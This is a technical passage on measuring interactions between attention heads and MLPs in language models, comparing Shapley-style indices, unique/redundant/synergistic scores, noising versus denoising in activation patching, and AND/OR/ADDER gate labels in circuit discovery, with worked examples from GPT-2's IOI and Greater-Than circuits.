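This ratio has an upper limit for synergy but not for redundancy. When two components help in both contexts, the joint damage is at least as large as either separate damage, so the ratio for synergy cannot exceed 1/2, its value for AND. For redundancy, the ratio is about 71 for the two DNABERT-2 rows and undefined for OR, where the separate damages are zero. Heads 5.5 and 8.6 have a ratio of 0.22, a little under half of the maximum for synergy.

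Dividing the interaction by the total v(N) − v(∅) avoids the problem with OR and gives +1 for AND and −1 for OR. For heads 5.5 and 8.6, the result is 0.50/3.68, or 14%. But the total depends on all the other components, and it can be small when helpful and harmful components offset each other.

The result also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the interaction by the sum of the separate effects. If the interaction is 1 on each of two prompts, and the separate effects add up to 2 on one and 10 on the other, the average of the ratios is 0.30, but the ratio of the averages is 0.17.

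These ratios do not show whether an interaction is unusual, because that requires comparing it with the interactions of other pairs. Good control pairs match the candidate in layer, type of component and the damage caused by removing each component alone. The 24 random pairs in the simulated fly do not meet this standard, because removing them did no damage. If an analyst picks the strongest of 325 pairs, the fair comparison is with the strongest pair in an equally large control set, because the maximum of many noisy values is large even when no pair interacts.

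### A study across layers

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) measured interactions between attention heads and MLPs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer language model. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), with five pairs of prompts that swap the roles of two people. For each pair, Khemais patched components from one prompt into the other and searched for up to six that together restored the original preference between the names.

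Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each, Khemais set the circuit's first head and first MLP to zero, separately and together, and computed the ratio above.

| Names | Preference restored by patching | Gap between patching and ablation | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 0.124 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 0.327 |
| Sarah, Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
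| Anna, Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | no MLP in the circuit |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | no MLP in the circuit |

The gap compares the effect of patching the circuit with the effect of zeroing it. Patching measures how much a component's contribution changes between prompts, while zero ablation measures its whole contribution on one prompt. A component that adds 5 to the logit difference on one prompt and 4 on the other has a patching effect of 1 and an ablation effect of 5 or 4. A component that adds 1 on one prompt and −1 on the other has a patching effect of 2 and an ablation effect of size 1. Neither effect limits the size of the other, so interaction sizes from patching and zero ablation are not interchangeable.

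The ratios also omit the sign. For Sarah and Tom, Khemais reports two positive separate effects and a joint effect 0.117 below their sum, which is a small synergy. The ratio of 0.066 implies that the separate effects added up to about 1.8 logits. Khemais looked for a rule to predict the sign from the separate effects and found none.

A small net interaction can also be made up of larger parts. In five small transformers, Khemais compared the actual effect of ablating components in several layers with a prediction that held all other components' outputs fixed. The discrepancy splits exactly into effects of editing each layer alone and a remainder that arises only across layers. Over 1,440 measurements, the median size of the discrepancy was 0.30 logits, but the median size of the cross-layer remainder was 0.59 logits, because the two parts often partly cancelled.

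The three pairs in Qwen show that a head and an MLP in different layers can interact measurably, but little more. Each ratio comes from one pair of names, so its variation across prompts is unknown. Khemais chose the components by an arbitrary tie-break and measured no control pairs. The highest ratio, 0.327, may therefore be typical of any head and MLP with similar separate effects. The range from 0.066 to 0.327 could reflect differences between names, layers or components.

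## Separate scores for unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

A signed score for a pair can be small because the two components barely interact, or because strong interactions of opposite sign cancel. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues argue that one signed number per pair cannot represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions at once, so they propose a separate score for each. Their argument is based on a model that computes the exclusive or (XOR) of three bits.

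### The XOR argument

The model outputs 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The players are the bits, and v(S) is the average output when the bits in S keep their values and the others are replaced with random bits. A single random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) is 1/2 unless S contains all three bits, in which case it is the model's normal output.

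The dividends of single bits and pairs are therefore 0, and the triple's dividend is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input. The game is the constant 1/2 plus a three-head AND multiplied by ±1/2.

The argument is correct so far. Aghilar and colleagues then claim that existing indices mishandle this triple. They say the Shapley interaction index gives each pair ±1/4, which makes a three-way interaction look like three pairwise ones, while Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair 0, which erases the interaction. The value ±1/4 is correct, since the Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the triple's dividend. But the zeros depend on the maximum order k.

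| Index | k = 2: single, pair | k = 3: single, pair, triple |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, ±1/6 | 0, 0, ±1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | ∓1/12, ±1/4 | 0, 0, ±1/2 |

At k = 3 the pairs score 0, but the triple is also scored and receives its full dividend. At k = 2 only the triple goes unscored, and the pairs have nonzero scores. Both indices are efficient, so their scores sum to ±1/2 in either case and the interaction cannot disappear from them. Aghilar and colleagues draw this distinction for n-Shapley values but not for the other two indices.

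XOR is also an odd example of one number conflating unique, redundant and synergistic contributions, because only synergy is present. Under the proposed scores, each bit has a unique contribution of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2.

Aghilar and colleagues report that, in small networks trained on this task, their scores recover up to 411 times as much of the interaction as the pair indices do. The values in their theorem give a ratio of 2 (1/2 against 1/4). They compute the pair indices on the prediction but their own scores on the loss. The pair indices are +1/4 on some inputs and −1/4 on others, while the loss does not change sign in this way. Averaging the pair indices over inputs would therefore leave almost nothing, which could explain the larger ratio.

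The weaker claim that averaging over contexts can hide an interaction still holds, and MAJORITY illustrates it better than XOR. The average gives MAJORITY's pairs a score of 0, the same as two heads that never interact. Aghilar and colleagues say their theorem concerns a particular kind of model and is not a universal impossibility result.

### Smallest, standalone and largest gain

Let g_i(C) = v(C∪{i}) − v(C) be the gain from adding component i to context C. The replacement scores use the smallest and largest gains over all contexts, and the standalone gain π_i = g_i(∅).

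U_i = min_C g_i(C), R_i = π_i − U_i, S_i = max_C g_i(C) − π_i.

The largest gain then equals U_i + R_i + S_i. For a pair, S_ij is the largest positive second difference across all contexts, and R_ij is the size of the most negative one. Either score is 0 if no second difference has the corresponding sign.

| Game | One head: U, R, S | Pair: S, R |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads that each add 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
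| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| OR | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Three-head AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The pair scores separate MAJORITY from independence, as intended. But they are identical for the two-head AND and the three-head AND, so an analyst could not tell from them that XOR involves a triple. The dividends up to order three show that it does.

The labels also depend on the baseline. R measures how far the gain falls below its value when every other player is ablated, and S measures how far it rises above that value. If the baseline were instead the gain with every other player intact, a head in AND would get R = 1 and a head in OR would get S = 1.

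Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, designed these scores for regression and called the method Hi-Fi. They took the three-way split from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several variables carry about a target. They used simulated detector data to predict whether a particle was a proton or a pion. Momentum had a small unique contribution (U), but it was synergistic with velocity and redundant with the scattering angle. The synergy arises because velocity and momentum together determine a particle's mass.

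Hi-Fi retrains the regression model for every subset of features, so it measures what a new model could learn from them. Aghilar and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and mask its inputs or ablate its heads, which measures what the existing model uses. This is the right measurement for a circuit, but it changes the meaning of U. For a broad class of regression methods, an extra feature cannot raise the error of a retrained model, so U is never negative. With a fixed network, U can be negative because restoring a head can easily make performance worse.

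With only two players, the new scores add no information about the interaction to the old one. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows this for a version of Hi-Fi based on information theory, where R and S are the positive and negative parts of one signed number, so at least one of them is 0. In one of the paper's examples, two variables carry one bit of redundant information and one bit of synergistic information, which cancel, so Hi-Fi gives 0 for both. With three or more variables, R and S can both be positive because they can come from different contexts.

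The same cancellation can occur between prompts. If the analyst averages over prompts before looking for extremes, heads that form an AND on some prompts and an OR on others can still get 0 for both S_ij and R_ij.

### Extremes and sampling

The largest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true maximum. In a study of ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts. Suppose two heads never interact and each measured second difference has an independent error with standard error 0.05. On average, the largest of the 256 values would be about 0.14 and the smallest about −0.14, so the pair would appear both synergistic and redundant. Repeating the study with new prompts and averaging the extremes does not remove this bias.

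Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues guard against it by building up the context one variable at a time and stopping when the change in the gain could be due to chance, which they judge by adding shuffled copies of the variable. Aghilar and colleagues rely on error bounds instead. If the estimated loss of every coalition is within ε of its true value, U is within 2ε, and R and S are within 4ε.

With many components, an analyst has to sample contexts. For each sampled context C, Aghilar and colleagues evaluate C, C∪{i}, C∪{j} and C∪{i,j} with the same replacement data. They call this diamond sampling because the four coalitions form a diamond in a diagram of all subsets. In the second difference, errors shared by coalitions that differ by one component cancel because those coalitions have opposite signs, while errors shared by coalitions that differ by both components add up because those have the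 same sign. Diamond sampling therefore helps only if the cancellation outweighs the addition.

On XOR, the method's variance was about 16% higher than with independent samples. For attention heads in the IOI task, it reduced variance for all 45 pairs tested, by a median factor of 886. That factor overstates the method's advantage, because the competing estimator drew a different context for each of the four terms. It also applies to the average second difference over contexts, not to the extremes that define S_ij and R_ij.

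Sampling also introduces the opposite error. If the search misses the most extreme context, it understates S_ij or R_ij and overstates U.

Aghilar and colleagues tested the scores on an artificial dataset with known roles: a redundant pair, a synergistic pair, a synergistic triple and one feature that acts alone. The correlation with the true roles was 0.98 for U and 0.91 for the pair synergies, but only 0.19 for R and 0.26 for the pair redundancies. A network trained on two redundant features may rely on just one of them, in which case masking would reveal no redundancy. Whatever the cause, the low correlations are a reason to trust the redundancy scores less than the others.

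### Ten heads in the IOI circuit

The experiment on GPT-2 small covers ten heads from the IOI circuit, few enough to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over 30 sentences containing unrelated names. They averaged the logit difference over 30 prompts and repeated the experiment using five random seeds to choose the prompts. The whole computation took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

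| Head | Role | Standalone gain | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-Inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
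| 8.10 | S-Inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

The S-Inhibition heads gain much more from the other heads than they lose to them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a consistent result when they independently measured all 144 heads. The S-Inhibition heads contributed between 0.51 and 1.21 in the intact model, but only between −0.02 and 0.25 when the rest of the model ran on a prompt with changed names. In the same measurement, Name Movers contributed less when the rest of the model was intact. Only head 9.6 clearly fits that pattern here, while head 10.0 has almost no redundancy and a large synergy.

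Aghilar and colleagues present heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 as their main finding because these heads have substantial synergy but activation patching barely detects them. This patching restores one head while the other nine are ablated. Ablating one head from the intact model is just as simple, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues found damage of at least 0.29 for each of the three heads that way, so an analyst could notice them without evaluating 1,024 coalitions.

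Head 9.6 has the largest R in the table, but at most 0.153 of it is redundancy, because that is the head's standalone gain and other heads cannot replace more than that. The remaining 1.214 comes from a context in which restoring the head lowers the score, so R combines redundancy with harm. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the negative U to 9.6 being a backup head, but Wang and colleagues list it as an ordinary Name Mover, as does the circuit summary in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

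The next table gives the average pair scores for each combination of roles, along with the results of a larger experiment on 26 heads.

| Roles | Ten heads: pairs | S | R | 26 heads: pairs | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| Induction, Previous Token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 12 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 | 6 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
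| Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 | 12 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| Name Mover, S-Inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | 16 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Induction, Name Mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 | 16 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 6 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| Previous Token, S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 12 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Duplicate Token, Name Mover | 3 | 0.118 | 0.149 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
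| Name Mover, Previous Token | 3 | 0.071 | 0.086 | 12 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
| Duplicate Token, Previous Token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Duplicate Token, Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | 12 | 0.198 | 0.244 |

The clearest results for the ten heads fit the circuit's wiring. Induction and S-Inhibition heads, which work in sequence, have high synergy and almost no redundancy. Duplicate Token head 3.0 and Induction head 5.5, which give the same signal, are purely redundant. Where R is at or near zero, no context produced a sizeable negative second difference, which suggests that noise did not inflate these scores much.

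In Aghilar and colleagues' results, synergy exceeds redundancy among the Name Movers (0.272 against 0.165) and among the S-Inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039). They had predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant. The appendix says that this prediction held, and a table caption calls the same-role pairs "redundancy-dominated", although the main text describes the S-Inhibition pairs as mildly synergistic.

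The appendix also lists heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the most synergistic pair, with S − R = 0.193. That cannot be right, because the four pairs that combine an Induction head with an S-Inhibition head average 0.380.

The two scores for induction heads paired with Name Movers are nearly equal, at 0.201 and 0.203. Separate scores should preserve this kind of result, but the paper's map of all 45 pairs shows synergy minus redundancy (S − R), the single signed number that the paper argues against. For this combination, S − R averages about zero.

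### The experiment on 26 heads

Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis on 26 heads to check whether the results depended on the choice of ten heads. They included three heads that are not in Wang and colleagues' circuit (5.6, 11.3 and 11.6), left out three that are (9.7, 10.2 and 11.9), and listed backup head 10.10 as a Name Mover.

The synergy between Induction and S-Inhibition heads persisted, averaging 0.475, compared with a redundancy of 0.045. Heads with the same role became slightly more redundant than synergistic. The addition of head 10.10 may explain part of the change for the Name Movers.

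The S-Inhibition group has the same four heads in both experiments, so its scores can be compared directly. Every context in the ten-head experiment is also available in the larger one, where the extra heads can be left intact. A complete search there on the same prompts therefore could not lower S or R, or raise the U of head 9.6. R rose from 0.039 to 0.158, but S fell from 0.200 to 0.148 and the U of head 9.6 rose from −1.214 to −1.061.

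An incomplete search is the more likely cause of this, though different prompts could account for some of it. The 26 heads have 67 million coalitions, and evaluating them all at the speed of the ten-head experiment would take about two and a half years. Aghilar and colleagues do not state how many they sampled, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score means that a pair never interacts strongly or that the search missed the contexts in which it does.

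## AND and OR dependencies between components

Searching many contexts for strong interactions takes a lot of compute. Most studies that look for important components use only two contexts. One is a run on a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and the other is a run on a similar, corrupted prompt, which does not. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but restores one component's clean output. Noising is another name for resample ablation, so the effect of noising component i is the damage d({i}).

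According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. They use the examples of an AND and an OR to explain why the two tests can give different results.

| Experiment | AND: score before, after | OR: score before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: break head 1, head 2 stays clean | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
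| Denoising: restore head 1, head 2 stays corrupted | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Head 2 gives the same results. Noising therefore finds both heads of an AND but misses both heads of an OR, and denoising does the reverse.

### Components in sequence

Real components often run in sequence, which affects noising and denoising differently. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" if it reads both words. Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion, but only the neuron restores it when denoised alone. The neuron's clean activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it makes the earlier parts unnecessary. Restoring the head alone does not help, because the neuron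 still reads a corrupted word in place of "Peace".

Heimersheim and Nanda add that AND structures can appear in transformers as components in series, such as a later head that depends on an earlier one. Under denoising, such a series acts as an AND only if the later head also depends on another input. Suppose head 1 writes a signal and head 2 only copies it to the output. Restoring head 1 in a corrupted run restores the output, because head 2 then copies the clean signal, and restoring head 2 alone also works. In an ablation game, the same chain is an AND, because head 2 keeps its replacement value when only head 1 is restored. The chain and a pair of necessary inputs both have a second difference of +1 in that game, so denoising can help to distinguish them.

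### The difference between the two effects

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the gap between noising and denoising is itself an interaction. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, and M(a) the output of component M on the clean prompt. Y(a) is the score on the clean prompt, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the score on the corrupted prompt with M's clean output inserted. Then

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′),

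noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

and noising effect = denoising effect + INT, where

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

Adding INT to the denoising effect cancels Y(a′, M(a)) and Y(a′), which leaves the noising effect.

INT is the second difference of a two-player game. The players are M and its bypass, which is all the routes by which the change of prompt reaches the output without passing through M. Every component has a bypass because the residual stream carries information past each layer. In this game, the denoising effect is M's dividend and the noising effect is its damage dividend. A positive INT means that M contributes more when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

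The paper calls the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE). These names can be confusing because Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect is the denoising quantity. INT is undefined under mean ablation because no prompt produces the average activation, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore a head.

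### Curvature and the choice of prompts

The size of INT depends on how far apart the two prompts are inside the model. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the prompts and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ(z) be the score as a function of the residual stream z that M writes to. The four runs in the definition of INT place z at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, integrating its second derivative over the parallelogram gives

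INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and so |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

H̄ is the Hessian ∇²Ψ (the matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is taken over the same parallelogram. If Ψ is affine there, INT is zero no matter how much the prompts differ.

For example, suppose the stream is a single number z that starts at 0, the score is z², M raises z by 1, and the bypass raises it by 2. INT is then 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which is the product of the two changes and the score's second derivative, 1 × 2 × 2. If a closer pair of prompts halves both changes, INT falls to 1.

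Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how noising and denoising rank attention heads, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names but 0.509 when all the names were new. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a range of years. The correlation could be much lower in larger models, such as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. On some models and tasks, the choice between noising and denoising largely determines which heads look important.

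Choosing very similar prompts reduces the disagreement, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. Under noising, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 when the names are swapped, but one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the names are new. Both prompts in the swapped version repeat a name, so comparing them does not test how the model detects the repetition.

A circuit-discovery method can do well on artificial benchmarks without being able to handle an AND or an OR. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers test circuit-discovery methods on the resulting models because they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, the absolute value of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores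 each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add.

### INT in the IOI circuit

For the IOI circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues used 1,000 prompt pairs, with new names in each corrupted prompt. The ranks below order all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
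| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

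The Name Movers behave somewhat like members of an OR. The clean output of head 9.9 carries "Mary", so inserting it into the corrupted run raises the score of the right answer, but the clean run can still produce that answer without it.

The earlier heads behave like inputs to an AND gate. Head 8.6 normally steers attention away from "John", but the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The Name Movers therefore still have no "Mary" to copy when the head's output is restored there. The model needs both the head's signal and the names, which explains why a head can have the largest noising effect in the model but almost no denoising effect.

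Head 10.7 also has a positive INT, but it is not a member of an AND. It lowers the score in both runs, and its INT is positive because it lowers it less in the clean run. The sign of INT is easier to interpret alongside the two effects it comes from.

INT also doesn't show which other components are responsible for its value. Backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all have a negative INT, but their interaction with the three Name Movers as a group is at most 0.02 in size, so the negative INT doesn't show that they duplicate the Name Movers.

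### Patching several components

To find interactions between particular components, an analyst has to patch them together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the damage from noising a set C is

d(C) = Σ denoising effects + Σ INT + Σ xINT.

The first two sums run over the components in C, and the last runs over all subsets of C with at least two members. The cross-interaction xINT is the same quantity as the damage dividend. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million cross-interactions, so the formula is practical only for small sets or a few groups of heads.

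Three small cases show how the terms fit together. In each, both heads are patched and the total damage is 1.

| Mechanism | Denoising effects | INT of each head | xINT of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two necessary inputs (AND) | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1 |
| Two sufficient inputs (OR) | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | +1 |
| Chain | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |

The AND and the chain have the same xINT but different INTs. In the chain, no information bypasses either head, so neither interacts with a bypass. Such pure chains are rare in real networks, because the later components usually also read from components outside the chain.

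In the Greater-Than circuit, some pairs of early MLP layers interact positively and others negatively. The paper measured these interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, using the mean logit of the correct years minus the mean logit of the incorrect years as the score. The table gives second differences, which have the opposite sign to xINT.

| Pair | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
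| MLP0, MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0, MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0, MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1, MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP1, MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
| MLP2, MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

The two negative values suggest that MLP2 is partly redundant with MLP1 and MLP3. Earlier work on this circuit had described these layers as a chain in which each layer depends on all the preceding ones, except that MLP2 does not depend on MLP1. A chain would give only positive values. The signs agree under both kinds of ablation, although the sizes differ by up to about 50%.

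### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the AND/OR distinction to label the connections in a circuit. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component (the sender) to another (the receiver). Several edges into the same receiver can form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately.

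The three gates were built in a tiny transformer with two heads. Each head writes a fixed number, and an activation function is applied to the sum x of the two numbers. ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Gate | Output | Neither head, one, both |
|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0, 1, 1 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x), with heads that write 1 and 1.5 | 0, 1 or 1.5, 2.5 |

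The curve for AND bends upwards, the curve for OR bends downwards, and the curve for ADDER is straight over the range in use. The interaction has the same sign as the curvature, as in the formula for INT, so it is positive for AND, negative for OR, and zero for ADDER over that range.

The gates explain why two goals in circuit discovery conflict. A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. A complete circuit contains everything that supports the behaviour, so removing it from the model should destroy the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND or ADDER but only one edge of each OR. The smallest complete circuit needs every edge of an OR or ADDER but only one edge of each AND, because removing that edge disables the gate.

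Most discovery methods use noising and aim for a small, faithful circuit, so they tend to omit OR edges. Which ones they omit depends on the method:

- ACDC, a greedy search, removes edges one at a time and leaves unimportant ones out. In an OR, the first edge it tests seems unimportant, which makes the second essential. The order of the search decides which edge survives.
- EAP estimates every edge's effect from gradients while the other edges stay intact. In the OR gate above, the gradient is 0 when both heads are on (x = 2), so EAP misses both edges.
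- EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once. It keeps one edge of an OR to stay faithful and drops the other to stay small, and its starting values determine the choice.

Under denoising, the same failures affect AND gates.

### Labelling the edges

Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions. They label an edge AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do.

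This rule works for a method like EAP, which tests each edge while all the others stay in their starting state. It fails for greedy search, as the paper's appendix implies. Noising an AND with two edges finds both. Greedy denoising restores the first edge, which has no effect, and leaves it restored, so restoring the second now has an effect. The second edge is then in both circuits, and the rule labels it ADDER. The same happens to one edge of an OR. Learned masks have a similar problem, because they can keep a single edge.

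A MAJORITY gate, in which any two of the three edges entering a receiver are enough, also causes problems. Breaking or restoring a single edge has no effect, so EAP would miss all three in both directions. A greedy search would discard the first edge and find the other two in both directions, so the rule would classify them as an ADDER. Chen and colleagues say that AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit. An OR of three ANDs can compute MAJORITY, but one receiver can also compute it directly as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), without separate AND and OR gates.

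The labels also depend on how many edges each direction returns. If the denoising circuit is too small, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. If it is too large, many ADDER edges look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found acceptable agreement when the sizes were about equal. They assume equal sizes afterward. But if two circuits have the same number of edges, each must contain the same number of edges that the other lacks, so the rule would find equal numbers of AND and OR edges in any model. The sizes match only approximately in practice, but the nearly equal numbers they report for ACDC may come partly from this assumption.

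One test of the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The method chose the edges by their individual effects, which partly guarantees the one-edge results. The comparison with two edges is more informative, though KL divergence exaggerates the joint damage of additive effects because it grows with the square of a small change.

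### What the combined method improves

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on IOI, Greater-Than and a task that requires choosing a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject. At equal circuit sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model more than removing one found with noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete. The difference was largest for EAP, which cannot find OR edges by noising.

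The combined circuits were also more consistent. For each method, the researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. On IOI, combining the directions reduced the average disagreement by these amounts:

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

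Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the additional OR gates in larger circuits. However, the reduction changes little relative to circuit size. For EdgePruning, it is 8% of the number of edges in the small circuits and 10% in the large ones. For ACDC, it falls from 3% to 2.5%.

Faithfulness hardly improved, except with EAP. The paper acknowledges this as its main limitation. It calls the contribution of logically complete circuits largely theoretical and says their superiority over existing circuits is hard to demonstrate directly. It proposes combining tasks as a future use. If one task needs an edge that the analyst must remove for another, the tasks don't conflict as long as the edge belongs to an OR gate in the first task.

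The labelled IOI circuit looks plausible. AND gates mostly combine heads with different roles, such as a Duplicate Token head and a Previous Token head that feed the same Induction head. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same role, such as several Induction heads that feed an S-Inhibition head. ADDER gates often combine early and late components, and they contribute most to the output. But these labels come from ACDC, so some edges labelled ADDER may belong to the other gates. Aghilar and colleagues also found an average synergy of only 0.04 or less for Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads, which gives little support to an AND between them. Their scores are for whole heads, which can affect the output by several routes, so an AND at one receiver remains possible.

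### Splitting a value function into AND and OR parts

Gate labels leave out the size of each dependency. Li and Zhang keep the sizes by splitting the value function itself into

v_AND(S) = v(S)/2 + p(S) and v_OR(S) = v(S)/2 − p(S).

As described earlier, the method expands the AND part in ordinary dividends and the OR part in damage dividends, then chooses the values of p(S) that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, a criterion known as the Lasso. The same procedure appears in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026).

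Without a criterion for separating AND interactions from OR interactions, the split is arbitrary. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) points out that one function can have two decompositions and that there is "still no standard way" to separate the two parts.

The Lasso criterion does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose two heads each independently add 1 to the score. The obvious description has one term for each head, but an AND of the two heads plus an OR of the two heads gives the same scores. The sum is 0 with neither head, 0 + 1 with one, and 1 + 1 with both. Both descriptions have two terms whose absolute values add up to 2, so the criterion cannot distinguish two independent heads from two heads linked by both an AND and an OR.

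Minimizing the sum of the absolute values of the AND and OR terms penalizes terms that cancel each other, but it does not always favour fewer or simpler terms. In any exact split, the terms other than those for the empty set add up to v(N) − v(∅). When this total is positive, all splits without negative terms therefore have the same sum of absolute values, which is the smallest possible.

MAJORITY needs negative terms, and it has ties as well:

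| Description of MAJORITY | Number of terms | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| AND of each pair (+1 each), AND of all three (−2) | 4 | 5 |
| OR of each pair (+1 each), OR of all three (−2) | 4 | 5 |
| each head alone (+1 each), AND of all three (−1), OR of all three (−1) | 5 | 5 |

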